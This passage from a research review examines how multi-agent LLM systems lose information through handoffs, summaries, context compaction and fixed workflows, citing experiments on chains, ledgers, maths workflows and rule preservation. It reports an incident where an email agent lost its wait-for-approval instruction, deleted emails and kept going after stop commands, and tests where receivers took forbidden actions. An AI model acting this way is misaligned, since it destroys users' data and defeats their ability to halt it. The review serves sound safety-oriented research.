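The rerun is good evidence that the original chain's fidelity depended on its prompt, but weaker evidence about what agents do by nature. The difference between the rerun and the inaccurate chains came close to significance (p = 0.079), so the comparison doesn't establish that the two are equivalent. Without the instruction, an agent still has to decide what counts as passing on a story, and a request that doesn't mention accuracy gives it more freedom to select and embellish.

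The other experiments fit this interpretation. Zeng told agents to pass on everything, and a strong model did so almost perfectly. Ghafouri and Ferrara told theirs to share "the important parts", and the text shrank from 195 words to about 50. Those agents lost two thirds of the details while doing roughly what the prompt asked. A survival rate therefore applies to a particular model, instruction and kind of text, and any claim that agents relay messages faithfully or distort them needs to specify all three.

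### Handing over what nobody has worked out yet

In all these chains, the first text already contained everything worth knowing. Agents at work often have to find things out as they go, and Liu designed his November 2026 experiment around this. In one of its 56 worlds with hidden rules, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, with no explanation on the screen. The player has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials, that one button starts a timed operation, and that the other completes it if the dials are right and the player has made one further move first.

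Each attempt at a world, called a life, is scored from 0 to 5, where 5 means reaching the goal. The rules stay the same from one life to the next, but the layout and starting values change, so a successor can't just copy a winning sequence of moves. All six models averaged at least 4.6 when given a 300-character note from the world's designer, and at most 2.2 when given no information.

Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain read the previous agent's 300-character note, played, and wrote a new note based on that one and its own life. The chains improved more slowly than the single agents, taking eight lives to reach the level that a single agent reached after two and a half to four. Over the last four lives, all six models scored 0.26 to 0.67 points lower in the chain than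 alone. The notes didn't transmit between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its own full history.

To find where the loss arose, Liu added two kinds of chain. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives instead of a note. In the other, agents still played from a 300-character note, but its writer could first read the complete record. Comparing the scores splits the loss into three parts, which the table gives in points for three models, each on the ten worlds where its loss was largest.

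| Model | Writing each note from the last one | Fitting the record into one note | Changing the agent | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 | 1.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 2.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 2.03 |

With Astra, fresh agents that had the full record did slightly better than the agent that had played throughout. Writing notes from notes caused most of the loss for the two stronger models, but Terra lost about as much from condensing the record once.

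Picking the worlds with the largest losses may exaggerate these figures, since some of those chains will have had bad luck. The result for Sol on all 56 worlds is a better guide. There, letting the writer see the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 60%.

When one of Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases. When a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. With these rates, the formula for restoring facts gives a plateau at 56% of the rules, and Sol's notes levelled off at about 50%. The agents preserved conclusions well, but often didn't see enough in a single life to reach new ones. An agent might see a lamp blink, not know that this mattered, and leave it out of its note. A later agent that could have combined the observation with its own then never learned of it.

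This explains why the loss was only 0.03 points in worlds that Sol could solve alone within two lives. It also explains why better instructions hardly helped. Liu asked writers to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, but neither instruction helped nearly as much as seeing the record. Longer notes did help. In the ten worlds where Sol found handovers hardest, notes of 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because they had room for observations that nobody could yet explain.

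The worlds are small and artificial, so the size of the loss may differ in software development or research. Liu ran the two additional chains with only three of the six models.

### How closely do these chains resemble working systems?

Few working systems pass a message through a hundred agents that only retell it. In the web shop's fixed workflow, the rule about the billing table passes through two handoffs between the analysis stage and the coding stage. At f = 0.95, it would arrive about 90% of the time, so the greater risk is that the analysis never mentions it. The note from accounts also remains in the company's files, where any agent with access can look it up. In a network, unlike in a single line of agents, an agent may also receive the same fact from several others.

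Agents at work also transform what they receive. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with real documents from 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. They paired each edit with its reverse, so a perfect model would have restored the original after every pair. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per expense type, then merge the files back in date order. The model made each edit in a new session, where it could see only the current state of the documents.

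After 20 edits, the three best models of spring 2026 had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. In longer runs the damage slowed but hadn't stopped after 100 edits. Documents often came through a pair of edits almost intact, and about 80% of the total loss came from occasional pairs that each lost at least ten percentage points. Neither decay model describes this uneven pattern well, and checking only one or two handoffs could easily miss the damage. Losses also varied by subject, and 17 of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly. Giving four of the models basic tools for editing files and running code made their results slightly worse.

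A single agent on a long job may be the closest everyday counterpart to a transmission chain, because its program replaces older history with summaries. If each summary builds on the one before, the agent is in the same position as the players in Liu's chain. The same happens when an agent briefs a subagent from a brief it was given. Liu recommends storing the full history so that the writer of each new summary can consult it, but that writer must then be able to read it all, which becomes harder as the job gets longer.

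## When does one agent with the full history do better than several?

An agent that does a whole job alone has no handoffs. If its history fits in the context window, everything it has read is still available word for word. Several agents may hold the same facts between them and still fail because a message left one out. The argument for using one agent rests on this difference, but it is weakened by assuming that the agent keeps and uses everything it has read.

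### The argument from practice

The best-known version of the argument is *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. It describes an agent that divides a task among subagents and combines their results. Suppose the task is to copy the mobile game Flappy Bird. One subagent, assigned the background, mistakenly builds scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. Another builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game, and the final agent has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

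Copying the user's original request to both subagents helps only a little. The main agent probably talked with the user and looked through files before dividing the work, and any detail from that stage could affect what a subtask means. Yan therefore recommended that agents share their full histories instead of single messages. Two subagents working at the same time can still clash, because each makes small choices that nobody specified, such as a drawing style, without seeing the other's. A better handoff wouldn't solve this, because the subagents make those choices after receiving it.

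The simplest design that avoids both problems is a single agent that works step by step. For jobs that outgrow the context window, Yan suggested adding a model that compresses the history into its key details, events and decisions, but warned that this is hard to get right.

The article offers examples and one company's experience, but no measurements. Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition had begun using several agents on a task, mostly in designs where only one writes code and the others search, advise or review. A review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, and about 58% of them are severe.

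The reviewer works best when it has none of the coding agent's history. It has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it questions what the coding agent took for granted, and its short context helps it notice subtle errors. The coding agent then uses what it knows of the user's wishes to decide which reported bugs to fix. On this account, the full history helps an agent make consistent decisions but can make those decisions harder to check.

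Cognition now also lets one Devin manage others on larger jobs. *Devin can now manage Devins* explains that in a single long session "context accumulates, focus degrades". The managing agent can read the complete histories of the agents under it, in line with Yan's original advice.

### One agent against five designs on an equal budget

Several agents usually generate more text than one, so a better score may come from the extra computation instead of a better arrangement. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave every system the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model generates to reason before it answers. Their questions were multi-hop, so each answer depended on a series of facts. For example, to say where the director of a particular film was born, a system must first identify the director.

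The study compared one agent with five multi-agent designs. One is a chain, in which a planner divides the question into steps, workers take the steps in turn, and a final agent writes the answer. The other four use parallel subtasks, specialists with different roles, a debate, or independent answers from which a judge picks one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

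| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Chain | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, no system had room for useful reasoning. With 1,000, the single agent did clearly better than the others. With 10,000, three of the other designs did almost as well, so the single agent's main advantage over them was that it needed less computation. The chain, which is the design that depends most on handoffs, never caught up.

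However, lost messages don't obviously explain the chain's errors. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 questions that the chain got wrong. In 23 of them, the right answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but disappeared before the end. In the other 101, it never appeared. The chain's reasoning in those cases covered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent's and drifted away from the question. The single agent also lost right answers: in nine of the 72 questions that only the chain got right, it wrote down the correct answer and then gave a different one.

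Tran and Kiela expected a single agent to do at least as well as several because, by the data processing inequality, messages can't contain more about the answer than the context they came from. This argument assumes the agent makes perfect use of its context, so they tested what happens when the context is damaged. With Qwen3-30B and 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent did better when 30% of the text was masked or replaced with random words, and the chain of agents did better at 70%. Deleting text or adding irrelevant sentences produced no such clear reversal.

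The experiment confirms that the ranking of one agent and several can reverse, but it doesn't show at what point that would happen in ordinary work. Few agents have to read text that is 70% random words. The questions were also short and the agents had no tools, so a single agent had little history to manage, far less than an agent that works for hours on a company's code.

### How one agent loses information

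The program that connects a model to its tools can discard information before the model reads it. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses faults from detailed records of an operating system's activity. The agent's program kept only the first part of each long tool result. In 720 runs, it shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results, about a third, although the longest prompt filled less than 6% of the context window. Among the shortened results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while a list later in the same text reached it in 4.7%.

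Sehgal and colleagues follow information through four further stages. The agent must act on what it reads before reaching its step limit, and the program must keep the result in the history. The findings must then reach the part of the system that writes the answer, and perhaps a store for later runs. Their system divides each investigation among workers, so some of the losses at these stages occur in handoffs. In a separate set of 554 workers, 51% stopped at exactly the step limit. Another 98 passed on nothing, which looks the same as finding nothing.

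To isolate the effect of shortened results, the researchers repaired the program and then put that one defect back. The agent named the faulty process in all 15 runs with the defect and in 14 of 15 without it. It could still find the process from shortened results because the process was so active that it also showed up elsewhere. With the defect, however, the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68, and the agent ran almost twice as many computations. On one larger recording, where the faulty process did not show up elsewhere, the agent was right in three of six runs with complete results and in none of five with shortened ones. The sample is small, but the difference between the two cases makes sense. If shortening removed the accounts note about the billing table from the end of a long search result, the agent could not learn the rule another way, because nothing in the code reveals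 it.

Text that reaches the model can still lose its influence as the context grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, gave a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. The context began with an instruction to finish with an answer line in a fixed format. The share of wrong numbers stayed between 3.5% and 6% at every length, but the share of responses without the answer line rose from zero to 25.5% (51 responses), and 47 of those 51 had the correct number. The model could still do the task, but it no longer reliably followed an instruction from far back in its context. Such an agent might edit the billing table correctly but do so two days too early because it missed an instruction to wait.

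When the history approaches the window's limit, most programs use compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes this as summarising the history or selecting parts of it, after which the agent continues from the result alone. The model can't see discarded information again in that session unless the agent retrieves it from a source outside its context. Programs often compact before the window is full because models work less well with long contexts. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) reports that across 4,892 compactions of real coding sessions, the median context shrank to 15.2% of its former size.

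The model that writes the summary has the whole current context, but *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that the model has to judge partway through a job what the rest of the job will need.

In 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. This had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in a post that Willison quotes, Yue wrote that the agent lost the instruction in the process and began deleting emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records that the agent also continued after repeated commands to stop, which the loss of the first instruction doesn't explain.

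*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreated the first part of the failure by asking an agent to suggest deletions and telling it to wait for approval before acting. The agent obeyed before compaction, but the summary then described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this kind of loss. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) forced models with million-token windows to compact their context after 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and their scores barely changed. But in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Benchmark agents can usually reread their requirements from files, whereas a user's restriction may exist only in the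 conversation. Letting the agent look things up in a saved file of the full history did not consistently raise scores.

Losing part of the history can also help. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports that its compaction system raised the success rate of a 27-billion-parameter model on long coding sessions by 12.3 percentage points. A much smaller model answered questions about past sessions better from the compacted version than from the complete history. The coding result was only just statistically significant, and the gain disappeared when the agents had little time. Still, the result fits the other evidence that a model can have more text than it can use well.

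### Weighing a long context against a handoff

One agent suffers from a growing context, and a series of agents suffers from handoffs. Anchan and Sen put both costs on one scale. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is

g = −log(1 − ε)

When the chance of failure is small, it almost equals the loss in nats, so a 1% chance of failure is a loss of about 0.01 nats. Under the model's assumptions that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the task, the probabilities of success multiply and the losses add up, so the whole task succeeds with probability exp(−total loss).

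Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task description takes up 1,000 tokens and every transaction adds 400, so at step *t* the context contains c = 1,000 + 400t tokens. The loss per step grows with the context:

g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c

At the first step, c is 1,400 and the agent has a 0.9% chance of failing. By step 100, c is 41,000 and the chance is almost 19%. Adding the losses over L steps gives

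loss for one agent = 0.007L + 0.001L(L + 1)

For 20 steps this is 0.56, and exp(−0.56) is about 57%.

Now suppose a fresh agent takes over after every five transactions. The first agent's loss is 0.065. Each later agent begins with the task description and a 300-token summary, which makes its context slightly longer and raises its loss to 0.0725. There is also the handoff tax, the fall in reliability caused by starting from a summary instead of the full earlier work, once one has allowed for the difference in context length. In the example it is 0.02 nats, about a 2% chance that the handoff ruins the task. Four agents need three handoffs, so

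loss for the chain = 0.065 + 3 × (0.0725 + 0.02) = 0.3425

and the chain succeeds about 71% of the time. The same arithmetic gives the other entries in this table.

| Transactions | One agent | New agent every 5 steps | New agent every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94% | 94% | 88% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% | 56% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 41% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% | 5% |

Anchan and Sen chose these parameters to be plausible and did not measure them, so the percentages are not estimates of how often real agents succeed. In this example, the single agent's loss grows with the square of the number of steps, because every step adds to the context of all later ones, while the chain's loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps. With five-step agents, the chain first outperforms the single agent at eight transactions.

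The handoff tax can be a good deal higher before the result for 20 transactions changes. The two systems would be equal if it were 0.0925 nats, or about a 9% chance of failure at each handoff. Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, however, since it incurs the tax 19 times instead of three. For a long task with a steadily rising loss, the best number of steps per agent is approximately

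√(2 × handoff tax / increase in loss per step)

Here the increase is 0.000005 × 400 = 0.002, so the best number of steps per agent is about 4.5. If the loss from each handoff were four times as large, the best number would double.

If a longer context did no harm, the chain could never outperform a single agent, because it would lose information at its handoffs and gain nothing in return. Tran and Kiela's theory describes this situation, which also applies to Ao and colleagues' ideal central decision maker. Short questions probably come close to it, which may be why a single agent did so well on them.

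In this model, a single agent that clears its context every five steps and continues from its own summary has the same losses as the chain. The losses depend on how often a system replaces its history with a summary, and on what the summary leaves out. The model also assumes a fixed loss at each handoff, but handoffs can differ greatly. In the web shop, most handoffs might lose nothing important, while one loses the rule about the billing table.

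### Testing the prediction

Anchan and Sen then ran a version of the ledger task with gpt-oss-20b. Some transactions refer only by number to others three to twelve steps earlier, so the agent needs its history or a good note to find the amount. Anchan and Sen measured how the single agent's failure rate rose as its context grew and, in separate runs, how much a handoff reduced reliability. They used these measurements to predict how often each system would succeed.

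Longer context hurt the single agent much more in this task than in the arithmetic test with irrelevant padding. The agent failed on 2.7% of steps when its context was below 2,000 tokens and on 71% when it was above 36,000. The estimated handoff tax was 0.036 nats, but the margin of error included zero. The predicted crossover was ten transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. The table compares predicted and observed success on 100 ledgers of each length. It excludes percentage fees because an earlier error in the balance makes a fee wrong even when the agent calculates it correctly.

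| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Chain, predicted | Chain, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The chain did better at all three lengths, and every prediction was within nine percentage points of the result. It also did better when only an exactly correct final balance counted, by 64% to 49% at 20 transactions.

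The chain's results are the better test of the predictive model. The single agent's predictions used failure rates measured in the same runs they were meant to predict, whereas the chain's prediction did not use data on its own success. However, the researchers settled the details of the analysis only after all the runs had finished. They ran no ledgers shorter than 20 transactions, so they tested which system does better on long ledgers but not the length at which one overtakes the other. The evidence covers one task and one fairly small language model.

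The task also made handoffs unusually easy. Anchan and Sen told each writer to include the balance, all amounts still on hold and the last twelve transactions, which is everything a successor needs. In most work, nobody can specify a note's contents so exactly. This is why Liu's players, who had to work out hidden rules as they went, did worse in a chain.

### A million handoffs

Handoffs can do little harm, even in the longest chain of this kind. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system assigned every move to a separate agent and made no mistakes. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually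 failed beyond five or six disks.

Each agent received the strategy, the previous move and the position of every disk. It returned one move and the new position. The system sampled several answers for each move and accepted the first that was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were often signs of confused reasoning. If each answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree, the right one wins with probability

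1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)³)

With p = 0.999, the vote is wrong on about one move in a billion, so the whole solution has a 99.9% chance of being correct, compared with almost no chance without a vote.

Voting could not have made up for information lost in handoffs. Over a million steps, a handoff tax of 0.00001 nats would reduce the chance of success to about 0.003%. The tax was close to zero here because the disks' positions can be described briefly and contain everything about the past that matters for the next move. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so no agent had to discover one. They acknowledge that a single agent could have written a short program to solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models could carry out a very long series of steps.

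Voting also relies on errors that differ between samples. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. At a few hard positions, the model o4-mini chose the same wrong move more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed it. Its success rate fell from 76% with 11 pieces on each side to 16% with 12. An agent that sees only one step cannot notice that an earlier move has led to trouble. When the agents worked out eight moves ahead at the difficult points, and the system combined forecasts from neighbouring positions, the rates rose to 100% and 56%.

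### How many findings reach the final answer?

In a ledger, a short note can stand in for a long history. A research report is different, because the final author may need hundreds of separate findings. He's study, published in September 2026, models how many of them get through. A single agent reads all N findings itself. In a system with k levels, agents at each level summarise what they receive for the level above. The expected number of findings in the final answer is

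Y = Cᵏ × μᵏ⁻¹ × N^(1 − δ)

C is the share of findings that survives a summary when there is no competition, μ is the probability that an agent understands its assignment, and δ measures how quickly findings crowd one another out.

Under this formula, splitting the work doesn't reduce crowding. One agent with 100 findings keeps a share proportional to 100^(−δ). If ten agents summarise ten findings each and another combines their summaries, each finding passes through two rounds. Each round keeps a share proportional to 10^(−δ), so the combined share is also proportional to 100^(−δ). The second level also adds losses from summarising and from misunderstood assignments.

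He estimated the constants from records of existing systems. In 600 research sessions, δ was 0.34, and an agent that found four times as many sources used only about 2.3 times as many. When a search returned a single result, the agent's next turn mentioned it 57.1% of the time, which gives C. In 1,012 records of multi-agent work, about one assignment in sixteen went off target. With these values, a two-level system delivers 53.6% as many findings as a single agent.

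That figure probably exaggerates the loss. An agent should ignore many search results, but the study counts each of them as lost information. The value of C also comes from an agent reading search results, while the formula applies it to agents reading one another's reports. The formula would also fail if a model could summarise ten findings with almost no loss but not a hundred. In that case, dividing the work could preserve more information.

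The second level protects the main agent from errors. Suppose 2% of findings are wrong. An agent that reads 100 of them has a 13% chance of seeing no errors, while one that reads ten summaries has an 82% chance if 2% of the summaries are wrong. But a worker that reads a false finding may well repeat it, so a summary of ten findings is likely to be wrong more often than a single finding. The calculation by He doesn't allow for this.

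Dividing a large job can also be cheaper, since a single agent rereads its growing history at every step. According to an estimate by He, two levels of agents begin to deliver more than one agent for the same spending at 403 findings. In a collection of real coding sessions, the median session had only 22 tool results with Claude Code and 40 with Codex. Agents started a subagent in 7.8% of these sessions, usually near the beginning, and were slightly less likely to do so as their context filled up.

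## What gets lost in a fixed workflow?

In a fixed workflow, the designer decides before the task arrives what each stage will pass on. A fact that the design has no place for, such as the web shop's billing rule, may be lost at the first handoff.

A fixed workflow is easier to check and debug than a system in which agents choose whom to write to and what to send. Every task takes the same route, so a developer who finds a mistake in the result can read the messages between stages in order and locate the first one that contains it. A program can check each message before passing it on, for example by rejecting a plan with an empty field or code that fails its tests. The designer can also test one stage on saved inputs without running the others.

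Automatic checks cover only what the designer thought of, and a form can be complete but have poor contents. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a chain of agents that reached a confident but unjustified probability in a forecasting task because the later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Even if a later stage notices a gap, it can't recover what the earlier stage left out unless the designer built in a loop or gave it access to the source.

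### The price of hiding the problem

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a workflow loses when its later stages can't see the original problem. Each stage was a single model call with a fixed instruction. The main workflow had four stages. The first listed the numbers in a maths problem and what had to be found, the next two set up the calculation and carried it out, and the last gave the answer in a fixed format.

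The researchers ran each workflow in two versions. In the strict version, every stage after the first read only the previous stage's output. In the re-grounded version, the later stages also received the original problem. The model, the instructions and the limit on output length were the same in both. The decomposition tax is the difference in accuracy:

tax = accuracy with re-grounding − accuracy without it

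Like the handoff tax, this measures how much is lost when an agent works from another agent's account, but it covers a whole workflow and is expressed in percentage points.

The study used 21 open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. Each test had 200 problems from either GSM-Hard, a harder version of a set of school word problems, or the more advanced MATH-500. The largest tax in the main tests was 40.5 points, for Gemma 3 12B, which solved 15.0% of the MATH-500 problems in the strict workflow and 55.5% with re-grounding. It solved 79.5% in a single call with no workflow.

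Most models lost less than that, but losses were common. Of the 20 models compared on the main workflow, 17 had a loss clearly above zero on MATH-500 and 16 had one on GSM-Hard. Newer models also lost accuracy. Gemma 4 12B, which solved 86.5% of the MATH-500 problems in one call, lost 37.0 points in the workflow.

Re-grounding makes the input longer, which might itself help. To check this, Bu and colleagues gave three models a version of the GSM-Hard problems with nearly every word blanked out. The blanked-out version added at least 60% as much text as real re-grounding but recovered none of the loss. Keeping half of the real words recovered almost none of it, and keeping three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. An excerpt from the original may therefore be a poor substitute for the whole.

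### Lists and relationships

How much was lost depended largely on the instruction to the first stage. Suppose Ana and Tom have 18 apples between them, and Tom has twice as many as Ana. The problem asks how many Tom has. A first stage told to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked" could write "18; 2; Tom's apples". If the next stage takes 18 to be Ana's share, it will answer 36 instead of 12.

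Bu and colleagues called this a condensing instruction. In the preserving version, they also asked for "every relationship stated between them". In a three-stage workflow, they combined each version with a request for either a list or ordinary prose. The table shows the resulting tax for Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| What the sender must keep | Written as prose | Written as a list |
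|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

A list did little harm as long as it included the relationships. Adding the clause about relationships to the list instruction lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Prose also limited the damage from the condensing instruction, perhaps because it is hard to write a sentence about two numbers without saying how they are related.

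Across all 118 main tests, the tax averaged 15.2 points with condensing instructions and 3.9 with preserving ones. The gap reflects format as well as what the sender kept, because the condensing stages wrote lists and the preserving ones wrote prose.

### Receivers that must commit

The receiving stage's instructions also mattered. A committed receiver had to output only the expressions to compute, while a re-deriving receiver could first reason step by step about what it had been given. In a four-stage workflow, requiring the receiver to commit raised the tax for 10 of 11 models on each benchmark. For Gemma 4 12B on MATH-500, the receiver's instruction made a difference of about 14 points, compared with about one point for the sender's.

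These results suggested a rule for designers, that only committed receivers lose accuracy. Bu and colleagues wrote down the rule's predictions before testing it on new workflows, and the rule failed. In one new workflow, both kinds of receiver came after a condensing stage. Showing Gemma 3 the problem again raised accuracy by 9 points at the committed stage and by 46 points at the re-deriving stage. The other three models also gained more at the re-deriving stage.

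The re-deriving stage was also the one that solved the problem, so the test doesn't show whether its instructions or its job made it so dependent on the original. The result makes sense either way, because letting a stage reason again doesn't restore a relationship that the message left out.

### Where to show the original again

Bu and colleagues tested which stage should receive the original problem if only one can, using a workflow with a single condensing step in the middle. Re-grounding the stage after that step did better than re-grounding the stage before it for all seven models on both benchmarks. With Gemma 3 on MATH-500, re-grounding every stage recovered 25.0 points of accuracy. Re-grounding only the stage after the condensing step recovered 23.5 points, while re-grounding only the stage before it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The earlier stage still had to pass the problem on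 as a short list, so giving it the original problem did little to help the later stages.

The median re-grounded workflow processed only 17% more tokens than the strict one. Where a single call did clearly better than the strict workflow, re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the difference. But re-grounding doesn't always justify using a workflow. The re-grounded four-stage workflow outperformed a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons.

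The evidence comes almost entirely from maths problems and from models that are small by the standards of late 2026. Two models also did a simple letter task, where their tax was lower in all four comparisons. The strict version is also harsher than many real designs, because it discards the problem and the outputs of all stages but the last.

Maths problems also suit re-grounding unusually well, since each one is short and contains everything needed for the answer. Users often leave necessary information out of their requests, as with the web shop's billing rule.

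Another option is to let a later stage ask for clarification. Bu and colleagues summarise *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which adds a component that asks a question when a message between agents seems faulty. This raised accuracy by up to 4.69% and response time by less than 10%. Re-grounding needs no extra call, but the designer has to know in advance which source the later stage will need.

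### When a stage passes on an assessment

In many workflows, one stage evaluates the material and the final stage reads only the evaluation. Fernandez (2026), in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, tested this design with three agents. A Collector turned a political claim into a neutral report, an Evaluator wrote a critical assessment of the report, and a Decider read only the assessment and chose one of six labels, from "pants on fire" to "true".

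The first test used 50 claims, split equally among the five labels below "true". With GPT-4.1-mini, the Decider labelled 48% of them "half true" and 42% "barely true". It never chose "mostly true", the correct label for a fifth of the claims. In a run with 500 claims, 91.4% received one of the same two middle labels. A single agent spread its answers more widely across the labels.

To find where the differences between claims disappeared, Fernandez used a program that represents each text as a point, with texts of similar meaning close together. For each true label, the centre *c* is the average of the points for its claims. With K labels, the separation S at a given stage is the average distance between the centres:

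S = average of ‖c(i) − c(j)‖ over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs of labels

The separation was 0.1480 for the original claims and 0.1484 after the Collector, so neutral rewriting did no measurable harm. After the Evaluator, it was 0.1328, a fall of 10.3%. With the same kind of Evaluator, it fell by 28.2% for film reviews and 9.1% for descriptions of emergency patients. (The paper's first version put the fall for political claims at 41.7%, because Fernandez had used Italian instructions with English claims.)

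Fernandez then changed the Evaluator's job, using a different sample of 500 claims whose separation was 0.1415 at the start.

| What the Evaluator did | Separation afterwards | Most common labels from the Decider |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the report on unchanged | 0.1418 | False |
| Looked for problems | 0.1180 | Barely true, half true |
| Weighed both sides | 0.1015 | Half true |
| Gave a score from 1 to 10 | 0.1110 | Pants on fire |
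| Looked for signs of credibility | 0.2052 | Mostly true, true |

The separation between the assessments hardly changed when the Evaluator forwarded the report word for word, so adding a stage did not reduce it by itself. Asking for a balanced view brought the assessments closest together, probably because the model wrote similar things about very different claims.

The measure doesn't directly assess accuracy. The Evaluator that looked for credibility increased the separation, but it also led the Decider to favour labels at the true end of the scale. Some of the change may reflect a shared writing style rather than lost evidence. The Decider favoured one label even when it received the unchanged reports, so the Evaluator can't be the only source of bias. The experiment gives designers good reason to compare an evaluating stage with one that simply forwards the report, but it doesn't estimate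 how many decisions an evaluating stage makes worse.

### Rules that remain in the text

Sun and colleagues distinguish between a rule still being available to a later stage and the rule still directing action. For example, the rule no longer directed action after a handoff described the missing security approval as a formality.

Their tests of shorter and longer handoffs measured both the state of the rule and the receiver's action. Each row below covers 48 episodes.

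| Handoff | Rule weakened or lost | Receiver chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statement of the obstacle | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal summary | 100% | 54.2% |
| Compressed summary | 100% | 83.3% |
| Most compressed summary | 100% | 79.2% |

A designer who tested only the final action would find no problem with the light summary, even though a quarter of those handoffs had already weakened the rule. The shorter versions also went through more simulated summaries, and in the last two the writer was also told that the others had agreed to deliver, so compression alone may not explain the increase.

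Where a handoff places a rule can matter too. When the writer had to fit the obstacle into an existing plan or deadline, the rule was weakened or missing in 65.3% of handoffs, and the receiver chose a forbidden action in 29.2%. When the handoff first stated the obstacle directly and then gave the plan, the rule was never weakened or missing. The two kinds of handoff differed in wording as well as order, but a workflow template can easily change both.

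In another test, Sun and colleagues restored one detail at a time. Without any repair, the receiver chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. Stating which condition was unmet reduced the rate only to 73.4%. Naming the person or office that could resolve that condition reduced it to 21.9%, and saying what to do in the meantime reduced it to 10.9%. An explicit stop label reduced it to zero.

When the stop label was the only repair, 73.4% of handoffs still failed to preserve the rule properly, by the researchers' measure. The receiving agent stopped, but a later agent might not know what had to happen before work could resume.

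Models differed widely. Over all conditions, including the ones where nothing went wrong, GPT-5.4-mini weakened or lost the rule in 22.7% of handoffs but never chose a forbidden action. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning turned on, weakened or lost the rule in 64.8% and chose a forbidden action in 58.3%. A workflow that is safe with one model may therefore become unsafe when the developer switches to another model, even if every instruction stays the same.

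### Facts that arrive without their restrictions

Some rules govern how an agent uses a fact rather than what it does next. For example, an assistant may be allowed to tell a meeting coordinator that a person is busy at three o'clock, but not that the person is seeing an immigration lawyer. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such restrictions are preserved when one agent passes information to another in *Facts Without Rules*. They wrote 36 scenarios in seven areas, including scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each contained facts that the next agent needed, sensitive details that it didn't, and phrases that limited how to use or interpret the information. These phrases included bans on disclosure, statements of who had provided something in confidence, and expressions of doubt.

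A language model scored how well each fact and each limiting phrase was preserved. An intact phrase scored 1, a paraphrase 0.75, a weakened version 0.35 and an omission 0. The baseline in the table combines several formats, from free text to structured fields. The other columns come from handoffs of at most 25 words.

| Model | Limiting phrases, baseline | Limiting phrases, 25 words | Needed facts, 25 words |
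|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
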